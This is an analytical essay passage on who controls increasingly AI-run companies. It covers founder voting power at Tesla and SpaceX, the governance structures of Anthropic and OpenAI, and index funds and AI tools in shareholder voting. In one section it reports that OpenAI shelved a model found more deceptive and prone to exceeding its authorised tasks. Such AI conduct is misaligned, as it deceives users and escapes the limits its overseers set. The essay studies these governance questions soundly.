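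A quarter of the votes would make Musk much harder to defeat, though it is far from a majority. If three quarters of the other shares take part in a contested vote, his opponents need 60% of those other votes to defeat him when he has 13% of the shares on his side, and 72% when he has 25%. By comparison, Rockefeller's expensive campaign at Standard Oil of Indiana won 59% of all the votes.

In September 2025, Tesla's board granted Musk an award of up to 423.7 million shares over ten years, which could increase his control of the company. The award has 12 parts of about 1% of the company each, according to Grogan-Fenn (2025), in *Tesla Trillion*, and could be worth almost $1 trillion. To receive all of it, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets. Particle.news' *Tesla Investors Approve Musk's Performance-Tied Pay Worth Up to $1 Trillion* lists these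 as a million humanoid robots, a million robotaxis, 20 million vehicles and 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. He must also remain chief executive for about seven and a half years before any of the shares vest.

Shareholders voted on the award only because Nasdaq's rules required it. Tesla is incorporated in Texas, where the law did not require a vote, according to the company's proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise funds on how to vote, recommended rejecting the award. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against it, citing the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders and the company's dependence on one person. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, also opposed it.

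More than 75% of the votes cast on 6 November 2025 supported Musk's pay award at Tesla. Musk and other insiders could vote, but The Advisors' Blog's *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025) shows that the pay proposals would have passed without their shares. Support in a separate advisory vote on executives' pay, for example, would have fallen from 78% to 69%. The other shareholders therefore chose to give Musk a path to greater control, though they knew he might leave if they refused.

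Musk then gained votes from an older award. Delaware's courts had cancelled his $56 billion pay package from 2018, but the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. Tesla agreed in April 2026 to deliver the roughly 304 million shares. According to Inside the Suits' *"Biggest product ever," said one day after signing for 20% control*, that brought his stake to 20.3%, and he can't sell the new shares until at least 2028. If he also earned most of the 2025 award, his stake would exceed the 25% he had asked for.

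### A merger would make the quarter irrelevant

Musk may get far more control over Tesla's robots than he asked for. In October 2026, Tesla and SpaceX each formed a board committee to consider a merger. They had not agreed on terms by Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. The plan under discussion would pay Tesla's shareholders in SpaceX shares and would need at least 1.98 billion votes, more than half of all Tesla shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Shares whose owners don't vote would count against it. If Musk's fifth of the shares counts in favour, he needs votes from about three in eight of the remaining shares.

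Suppose SpaceX bought Tesla by giving Tesla's owners as many new one-vote shares as SpaceX has shares now. Musk would receive about a fifth of the new shares and have roughly 72% of the votes in the combined company. Tesla's other shareholders can outvote him now but couldn't after the merger, so the merger vote could be their last chance to decide who controls Tesla's robots.

Musk has said he is staying out of the negotiations, but SpaceX says any deal needs his approval, according to 李 (2026), in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, notes that the chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board and that a merger would make Musk's Tesla awards pay out quickly. Berle and Means worried about this kind of conflict of interest in 1932. These conflicts could make the merger price unfair to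 Tesla's shareholders, but even a fair price would leave those shareholders without control.

### Whether a secure founder would resist automation

A founder's extra votes could help people keep control of an automated company by removing the threat of a takeover. Nobody can take over Meta or SpaceX without the founder's consent, so a founder who wanted to keep people in charge could ignore any bids and pay for staff who understood the business well enough to correct its AI.

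Companies usually defend multi-class shares by saying that they let a founder take a longer view. But the shares only protect the founder from being outvoted. Customers could still leave for cheaper rivals, and lenders could still refuse to finance new data centres.

It is also unclear why a founder would want to give up profit. Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX pay him for reaching enormous market values, and Tesla's also pays him for deploying a million robots. Other shareholders can't force him to automate, but the awards give him strong reasons to do it. Zuckerberg has used his freedom from investors to spend heavily on AI, which is evidence that founders can ignore short-term profits, but not that they would slow automation.

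The case against founders who can't be removed is that any chief executive can turn out to be wrong. Davis argues that the checks on American companies, such as audits and pay in shares, work only if somebody can eventually replace the person in charge. Good incentives don't help when a chief executive is incompetent or has lost his judgement. The power to replace him matters even more at an automated company, because most of the employees who might have refused an order or warned the board would be gone.

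If the founder of an ordinary company came to approve whatever an AI recommended, shareholders might notice the problem and vote to replace her. Other shareholders couldn't do this at a company like SpaceX, where the founder controls most of the votes. Only the founder could then overrule the AI, and she would be the person least likely to question its decisions.

How much a founder's votes help people keep control therefore depends mostly on the founder's character. A cautious founder could resist pressure that would force out the chief executive of a company like Nvidia, while a reckless one could legally automate a company's entire management. Investors can judge the founder's character before they buy shares, but they can't outvote the founder if they later change their minds.

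### Research on extra votes and time limits

Research on multi-class companies suggests that founder control is worth more to investors at first than later. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste's *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* compared American companies that had two classes of share with similar companies that had one. Those with two classes tended to have higher valuations when they went public, but the advantage disappeared as they aged. Railpen likewise tells the companies it invests in that any initial benefit fades quickly.

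One response is to let the extra votes expire. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose founders kept their extra votes indefinitely with companies that set a time limit. Their valuations were similar at first, but seven or more years after going public, the companies without a limit were worth significantly less relative to their assets and earnings. The comparison can't show that the limits caused the difference, because founders who agree to a limit may also run their companies better in other ways. The average is also a poor guide to the most successful companies, such as Meta and Alphabet, which have been public for 14 and 22 years.

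Shareholders at both companies have proposed that the board phase out unequal votes within seven years or another period it can justify. These proposals include PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The founders can vote such proposals down. Investors have the most power to obtain a time limit on unequal votes before a company first sells shares to the public, but SpaceX's investors did not get one. Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares elect most of the board for as long as any of those shares exist.

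None of this research measured whether people kept control of a company's decisions, and a time limit on a founder's extra votes could make that harder. If SpaceX had accepted a seven-year limit, its founder would lose his extra votes in 2033, possibly just when AI could manage the company better than people. Control would then pass to investors, many of them funds that have promised their clients good returns. These investors could remove a founder for being reckless, but also for being cautious and refusing to automate.

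### Who inherits the votes

Every founder eventually dies, and many lose some of their abilities first. Nvidia's board could choose a successor to Huang as it would for any other chief executive. At Tesla, Musk can't receive the last two parts of his 2025 pay award without helping to prepare a plan for his own succession. Succession is harder at Meta and SpaceX, where somebody also inherits the power to choose the board.

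SpaceX's Class B shares become ordinary shares when their owner sells them, but the charter makes exceptions for family members, estate planning and certain trusts and charities. New Class B shares can go only to Musk, his family and entities the charter permits. The shares' extra votes can therefore continue after Musk's death, even though his judgement was supposed to justify them.

Musk is the trustee of a trust that holds about two thirds of the Class B shares, and he can revoke it. If a new trustee took over all of these shares with their extra votes, that person could choose five of the eight directors, even though investors would have had no say in the trustee's appointment. If Musk became incapacitated, only the Class B votes could remove him, so his removal would depend on whether the trust's private terms let someone else vote its shares.

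The new trustee could also be in the position of the guardian in Gardiner Means's example. If several heirs shared the votes, they would have to agree with one another, as Page and Brin do now. Either way, the new holders might know little about rockets or AI. They would have as much formal authority as the founder had, but would rely far more on the existing management, human or AI, to tell them whether it was doing a good job.

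## Trusts, foundations and boards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the AI models Claude and ChatGPT, let a body with a public mission choose most or all of their directors. They are trying to avoid both the danger of a reckless founder whom nobody can remove and the danger that investors will force out a cautious one. Such a body could protect a chief executive who accepts lower profits for the sake of safety and dismiss one who ignores it.

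Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit, but it does little to compel them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors strike the balance, and at a listed company they generally need shares worth about $2 million. How directors use this discretion depends on who chooses them.

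### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company has five classes of share (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026; company filing). Classes F and T have one share each.

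| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A holding company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything except the trust's directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
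| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Four people currently serve: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Gardiner Means's comparison with the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect his successor, fits this arrangement fairly well.

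The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. In principle, those four could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, although he and his co-founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes. Nobody has comparable power over Elon Musk at SpaceX.

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but it does not have the final say over one of them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, when the trust picks this designated director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees. The trust can therefore count on only three seats, and needs either the committee or the employees to agree on the fourth to secure a majority.

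Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires that committee's members to be independent directors, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. This exemption allows a founder to help decide whether to accept the trust's choice of director.

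The trust can also lose its majority if one of its board seats is empty. In October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, so its directors made up half of a six-member board. Under the charter in force early that month, before Anthropic's listing, the chief executive broke any tie.

### The founders' single share

The founders' control is newer than the trust. In August 2026, Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Its leaders had never had such votes before. The company then asked existing shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic justifies this by saying the founders are "distinctly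 equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The founders' single Class F share elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and decides most other shareholder votes. New shares don't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so investors decide the outcome. The founders lose control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

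Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figures for the whole company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company without reducing their votes. They would then gain less from a higher share price and bear very little of the losses if they managed the company badly, though each would still own nearly $4 billion of stock at the offer price.

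Once the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. The trust would keep its own share, which does not expire, and would then have more power over the board than any other single party.

### How the trust could lose its powers

The people who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust allowed for it to be amended. Under the original terms, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could agree to a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company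 would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

This last route drew early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes, because shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and the company had not published the details. The trust agreement was still private as of early October 2026, according to loops, who found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the private agreement.

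The October filing changed who could threaten the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to supervise, to overrule or remove it by acting together, while outside investors can't remove it by themselves. The founders' need for employee support is a real obstacle, since some employees joined Anthropic because of its mission. But employees also own shares and work for the founders.

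Under the 2023 terms, the company could sue the trustees to enforce the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The public, which the trust is supposed to benefit, had no such right. Delaware's law on purpose trusts permits enforcement by the company and its shareholders because these trusts have no individual beneficiaries to complain if the trustees neglect the purpose.

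Structures like this can last. At the New York Times Company, whose share structure Lichtenberg compares with Anthropic's, a family trust has elected most of the directors for decades. But that family owns much of the company and has run the newspaper for generations. Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake, which makes them harder to tempt with profits but also gives them less reason to endure a long, unpleasant fight with the founders.

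### OpenAI's non-profit and its restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

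OpenAI later tried to loosen this control. Under its proposals, the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants and had little influence over the business, the tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say because they supervise charities in their states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

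In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. At the restructuring, Microsoft had about 27%, employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, and OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation therefore has a large financial interest in the company's growth, while Anthropic's trust has no financial interest in Anthropic's growth.

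The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions:

- The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must set aside shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
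- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation chooses all the directors, while Anthropic's trust chooses four out of seven. On safety, OpenAI's directors don't have to balance the public interest against profit. State officials who own no shares can also hold OpenAI to the conditions it agreed to.

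Many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, which weakens the foundation's oversight. Someone who helped approve a product launch as a company director would be checking their own decision as a foundation director. Aprill thinks the settlement improved on the earlier plans, but says of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

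### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Under OpenAI's original structure, the non-profit's board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The law firm that later reviewed the decision found that the board had acted within its broad discretion.

OpenAI's directors could not make their dismissal of Altman last. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at $86 billion. The board appointed two interim chief executives within three days. On 21 November it agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

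Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could hire OpenAI's staff, which turned out to matter more. Like Rockefeller at Standard Oil of Indiana, the directors needed more than votes. They never convinced employees that dismissing Sam Altman was justified, and no replacement could have run the company without its staff. In practice, the board could not replace the person in charge, so it did not control the company.

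Altman's dismissal in 2023 is weaker evidence about safety. The review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust between him and the directors rather than concerns about safety, so the episode doesn't show that investors defeated a board that was trying to stop a dangerous product. But if a board ever does try, legal rights alone won't be enough. The board didn't lack legal rights in 2023, so the stronger rights that the attorneys general have since given the foundation don't address the problem it had then.

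### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The board had the formal right to change the policy and was supposed to consult the trust. Neither the trust nor any director publicly objected.

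Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing. Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company even if no other company does, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

The argument may well be right, since a pause by one company out of several might achieve little. But it would also justify dropping almost any burdensome commitment that rivals don't share, including a promise to keep people in charge of management. The trust also does not block this kind of pressure. The company's leaders had concluded for themselves that they must not fall behind, so investors didn't need to outvote anybody.

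### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

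According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses each model, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The people who wanted to wait prevailed, apparently without the foundation's committee having to use its power to halt the release. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

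This is good evidence that a company that relies on investors to cover its losses will sometimes give up a product for safety's sake. But the sacrifice was limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and customers waited only weeks for a new model. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to give up the product, since an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to businesses. A model that was dangerous to the public but excellent for paying customers would be a better test.

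The decision also came from executives who could have decided the other way. The committee didn't need to intervene, perhaps because its existence made them more careful, or perhaps only because they already agreed with the committee. Nobody will know how much power the committee has in practice until it opposes a model release that Altman wants.

### What critics say, and how the companies answer

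On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its dropped commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

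In the filing, Anthropic had already warned investors about catastrophic risks from AI and described its structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz summarises its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI increasingly improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. The statement's signers and Anthropic therefore largely agree about what Anthropic is doing but disagree about whether the danger of falling behind excuses it.

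*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises the argument that Anthropic's board and trust are opaque and open to investors' influence, that at least one director chosen by the trust had shown no interest in catastrophic risk, and that fundraising and competition guide the company more than its formal safeguards do. Mowshowitz, a milder critic, thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to ensuring AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds support his view, although Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, and trustees can take advice.

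Legal scholars have mostly stressed how much these arrangements depend on individuals. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Aprill notes that outsiders can hardly judge how well these companies are governed, because the companies don't have to publish much about their governance.

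### Whether these bodies resist investors

Anthropic is well protected against its shareholders. In the filing, it warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock, but the shares rose 17% on their first day. Investors seem willing to pay for a share in the profits without any power over the company, though they may expect the founders to pursue growth anyway.

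Contracts can put pressure on a company even if votes can't. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the same rate.

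Anthropic can probably meet these obligations if it keeps growing. Mowshowitz reports that it is profitable and has $131 billion on hand, which gives it more room to make unprofitable decisions than OpenAI has. But the trust's power to replace directors doesn't release the company from its leases. If the trustees concluded in 2028 that Anthropic should stop training larger models for two years, their directors could order it, but the company would still owe rent on data centres it had leased expecting to sell far more AI. The trustees would have to persuade the directors, and the directors would have to persuade the executives, that a pause was worth the risk of bankruptcy.

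OpenAI's foundation has stronger formal rights than Anthropic's trust, but OpenAI depends more on outside money. Investors can't replace the directors, but they can refuse to fund another year of losses. If they did, the foundation would have to choose between a safety decision and the value of its stake in OpenAI, which is its largest asset and pays for its charitable work.

### Whether they would stop a company automating its management

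These arrangements were not designed to keep people in management jobs. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects. But Anthropic's executives could hand budgets, hiring and planning to Claude without asking the trustees, who could respond only by changing the board.

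The public purpose wouldn't clearly forbid it either. One director could argue that responsible development requires people to make the important decisions, while another could argue that an AI manager makes fewer mistakes, or that Anthropic must automate to stay ahead of less responsible rivals. The company has already used a similar argument about rivals to drop its promise to pause.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power, because it can require changes to safety procedures. Its best-known power is to halt the release of a model, but a company may not need to release a model that it uses to run its own offices. The committee could argue that internal use is still a safety issue, and the directors would then have to ignore the money that automation might save. But somebody would first have to recognise the gradual replacement of managers as a safety issue, and it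 could easily look like an ordinary efficiency programme.

Trustees and foundation directors are badly placed to notice if people are losing control of a company. They learn about the company mainly from its directors and executives, who may themselves depend on what an AI reports. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees and foundation directors have a great deal of formal authority but very little chance of working out the right answer for themselves. After five years of excellent results, Anthropic's trustees could reasonably conclude that the company was well run, even if its executives no longer understood most of the decisions they approved.

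Automation would also change the role of employees, who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 and have a formal vote at Anthropic. If AI reduced Anthropic's staff from several thousand to fifty, those fifty would presumably cast the employees' votes. Most of them would be senior people whom the founders had chosen to keep. Their vote would then do little to restrain the founders, who could overrule the trust more easily.

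At OpenAI, on the other hand, the board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive if AI did the staff's work, because a threat by the staff to leave would have little effect. The outcome would instead depend on whose instructions the AI followed during the dispute. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when those instructing the model disagree about safety. If Claude reliably followed this, it might obey a board that the founders opposed. A trust that elects a majority of the directors would then have more real power in an automated company than OpenAI's non-profit had over a company staffed by people, provided that the executives had not changed the model's instructions first.

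## Shareholders who leave their votes to funds and software

Outside shareholders cannot replace the board at Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, but they can at companies with one vote per share, such as Nvidia and Tesla. If AI came to manage those companies, this vote would be the owners' main way to correct it. But many owners invest through funds that vote for them, and some fund managers now use AI to work out how to vote. Software can therefore take over the voting while people still own all the shares, whereas Scott Alexander imagined an algorithm buying them.

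### From a saver to the company meeting

Suppose a nurse pays into a workplace pension, and the pension fund puts her money in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list. One of those companies makes robots. A dissident investor has proposed three new directors for its board because he thinks the current members no longer understand what the company's AI is doing.

A nurse whose pension fund invests in an index fund gets no ballot, because the index fund owns the shares. The pension fund's trustees chose the index fund, perhaps for its low fees, and left the voting to the firm that manages it, such as BlackRock or Vanguard. That firm's stewardship team writes a voting policy and applies it to thousands of companies. The team may also pay a proxy adviser, such as ISS or Glass Lewis, to study the documents for each shareholder meeting and recommend how to vote.

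In a contested election like this one, somebody on the stewardship team will probably read both sides' arguments and decide, but perhaps nobody will on routine matters. Many investment managers treat the proxy adviser's recommendations as default instructions, which become votes unless someone steps in. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the head of investment management at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) cites research on funds whose votes match ISS's advice almost perfectly, a practice known as "robovoting" that began long before chatbots.

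An analyst at the proxy adviser may therefore be the only person who weighs a particular proposal. ISS publishes guidelines for its analysts, but these leave them more and more discretion. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) reports that nearly 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholders' proposals called for a case-by-case judgement by 2021, up from about 15% a decade earlier.

### Why owners and their funds study so little

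A small shareholder has almost nothing to gain from studying a vote. Suppose she has $10,000 in one company, and the right decision would raise the company's value by 1%, or $100 for her. If her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, her expected gain is

$100 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.0001,

which is a hundredth of a cent. If the documents took an hour to read and she valued that hour at $20, her vote would need a one-in-five chance of being decisive to make the reading worthwhile. She is sensible to ignore the vote, even if the decision matters enormously to all the owners together.

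Hu and colleagues report that individual investors vote only 32% of the shares they hold directly. According to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs shares skipped a 2025 vote on $80 million in bonuses for two executives.

An index fund with $1 billion in the same company is much more likely to affect the result, but its manager hardly profits from voting well. If the investment gained 1%, the fund's savers would be $10 million richer, while the manager, charging 0.04% a year, would collect an extra $4,000 a year. Managers therefore spend little on oversight. Research from 2019, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that for every billion dollars BlackRock had in a company, it spent less than $5,000 and four working days a year overseeing that company. Vanguard and State Street, the other two big index fund managers, spent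 about half as much.

A fund manager that wanted to oversee companies more closely would have to raise its fees, and savers would move to cheaper rivals. Those rivals hold the same companies, so they would benefit from its work without paying for it. An index fund also can't sell its shares in a badly run company, because it has to hold every company in its index. Competition may therefore push companies to automate their management while leaving their largest shareholders with little money to check the results.

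### How much the largest managers can decide

Index funds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting*, a 2026 summary of the same research. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own about 20% of the US stock market, according to Goswami's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (2025). Their share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because so many other shareholders don't vote. If a quarter of a company's shares don't vote, a 20% stake carries 27% of the votes.

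The three managers rarely help to replace a board. Goswami reports that in 2025 Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the board nominees of dissident shareholders at some 3,000 American companies, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. Many of those nominees may have deserved to lose, but the managers' votes can make a board almost impossible to remove.

Suppose the robot maker's founder has 20% of the votes, as Elon Musk does at Tesla, and sides with the board. Index funds have 25% and other investors have 55%. If all the other investors vote, the dissident needs the following share of their votes to win.

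| What the index funds do | Other investors' support the dissident needs |
|---|---|
| Vote with the board | 91% |
| Don't vote | 68% |
| Split their votes as the other investors do | 63% |
| Vote with the dissident | 45% |

A few people can make this choice for millions of savers. Hu and colleagues count a dozen or so professionals who vote the three managers' shares in America's largest companies. Each manager is now splitting its voting team into two groups with separate policies, according to *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*, so one manager's funds might back both sides of a contest. This spreads the power a little more widely but doesn't give savers any of it.

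### AI tools that recommend votes

In January 2026 the asset management arm of the bank JPMorgan Chase said it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Banking Dive reports that the tool is meant "to help make voting decisions", and Private Banker International reports that it produces recommendations for portfolio managers, so people still decide how to vote. *Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo, another large American bank, is also moving from proxy advisers to an AI-driven platform. It is less clear how closely Wells Fargo's staff review the votes.

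How often portfolio managers overrule Proxy IQ would be the best evidence of whether they have real authority over these votes. The SEC official who complained about defaults was enthusiastic about AI agents that could read hundreds of companies' documents and recommend votes almost for free. He wanted them to support human judgement without replacing it, but people can leave an AI's recommendation in place as easily as one from ISS.

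The proxy adviser Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would stop giving clients a single standard recommendation and would instead help them apply their own policies. Software is well suited to applying hundreds of different policies to thousands of meetings. Glass Lewis' *AI and the Fiduciary Test* tells investors to ask what people do in any AI voting system and who is accountable for the exceptions. This is good advice, but Glass Lewis also has an interest in making clients wary of replacing the firm with a cheaper tool.

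Carter, Carlock and colleagues report in *Staying Alive* that the proxy adviser ISS backed 46% of shareholder proposals on social issues in 2024 and 13% in 2026. They think political scrutiny is a likely reason. Most of the drop came before President Trump's December 2025 order against proxy advisers. If a few AI models came to advise most investors, a government that wanted to influence how shareholders vote could target those models just as easily.

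So far AI tools have not displaced ISS. At large American companies' meetings in the first half of 2026, executive pay plans that ISS opposed got 28 percentage points less support than those it backed. The gap was 26 points a year earlier. It must exist partly because investors and ISS dislike the same pay plans. Investors can ignore the advice, as Tesla's did when they approved Musk's pay award against the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis.

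SEC chairman Paul Atkins said on 3 December 2026 that investment advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). The same would presumably be true if they used an AI tool. Clients could then blame the investment adviser for a careless vote, but only if they noticed it.

### Votes that follow a rule

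Some votes are already cast without a person or an AI deciding each one. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced voting-choice programmes, in which savers pick a general policy once from a short menu and a proxy adviser applies it at every meeting. The saver never considers the robot maker's directors.

By the end of 2024, Vanguard had invited more than a million people to join its trial letting savers choose a voting policy, and about 40,000 had accepted. Most of them chose policies that favour management. If every saver in an index fund had voted as they did, two shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 would have failed. Giving savers this choice could therefore make boards more secure, at least with the policies now on offer.

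The oil company ExxonMobil has a simpler scheme for individual shareholders, which the SEC allowed in September 2025. They can sign a standing instruction to have their shares voted with the board at every meeting. Hu and colleagues estimate that if individual investors' shares had always been voted with the board, the outcomes of 1,439 of about 645,000 votes since 2005 would have been different.

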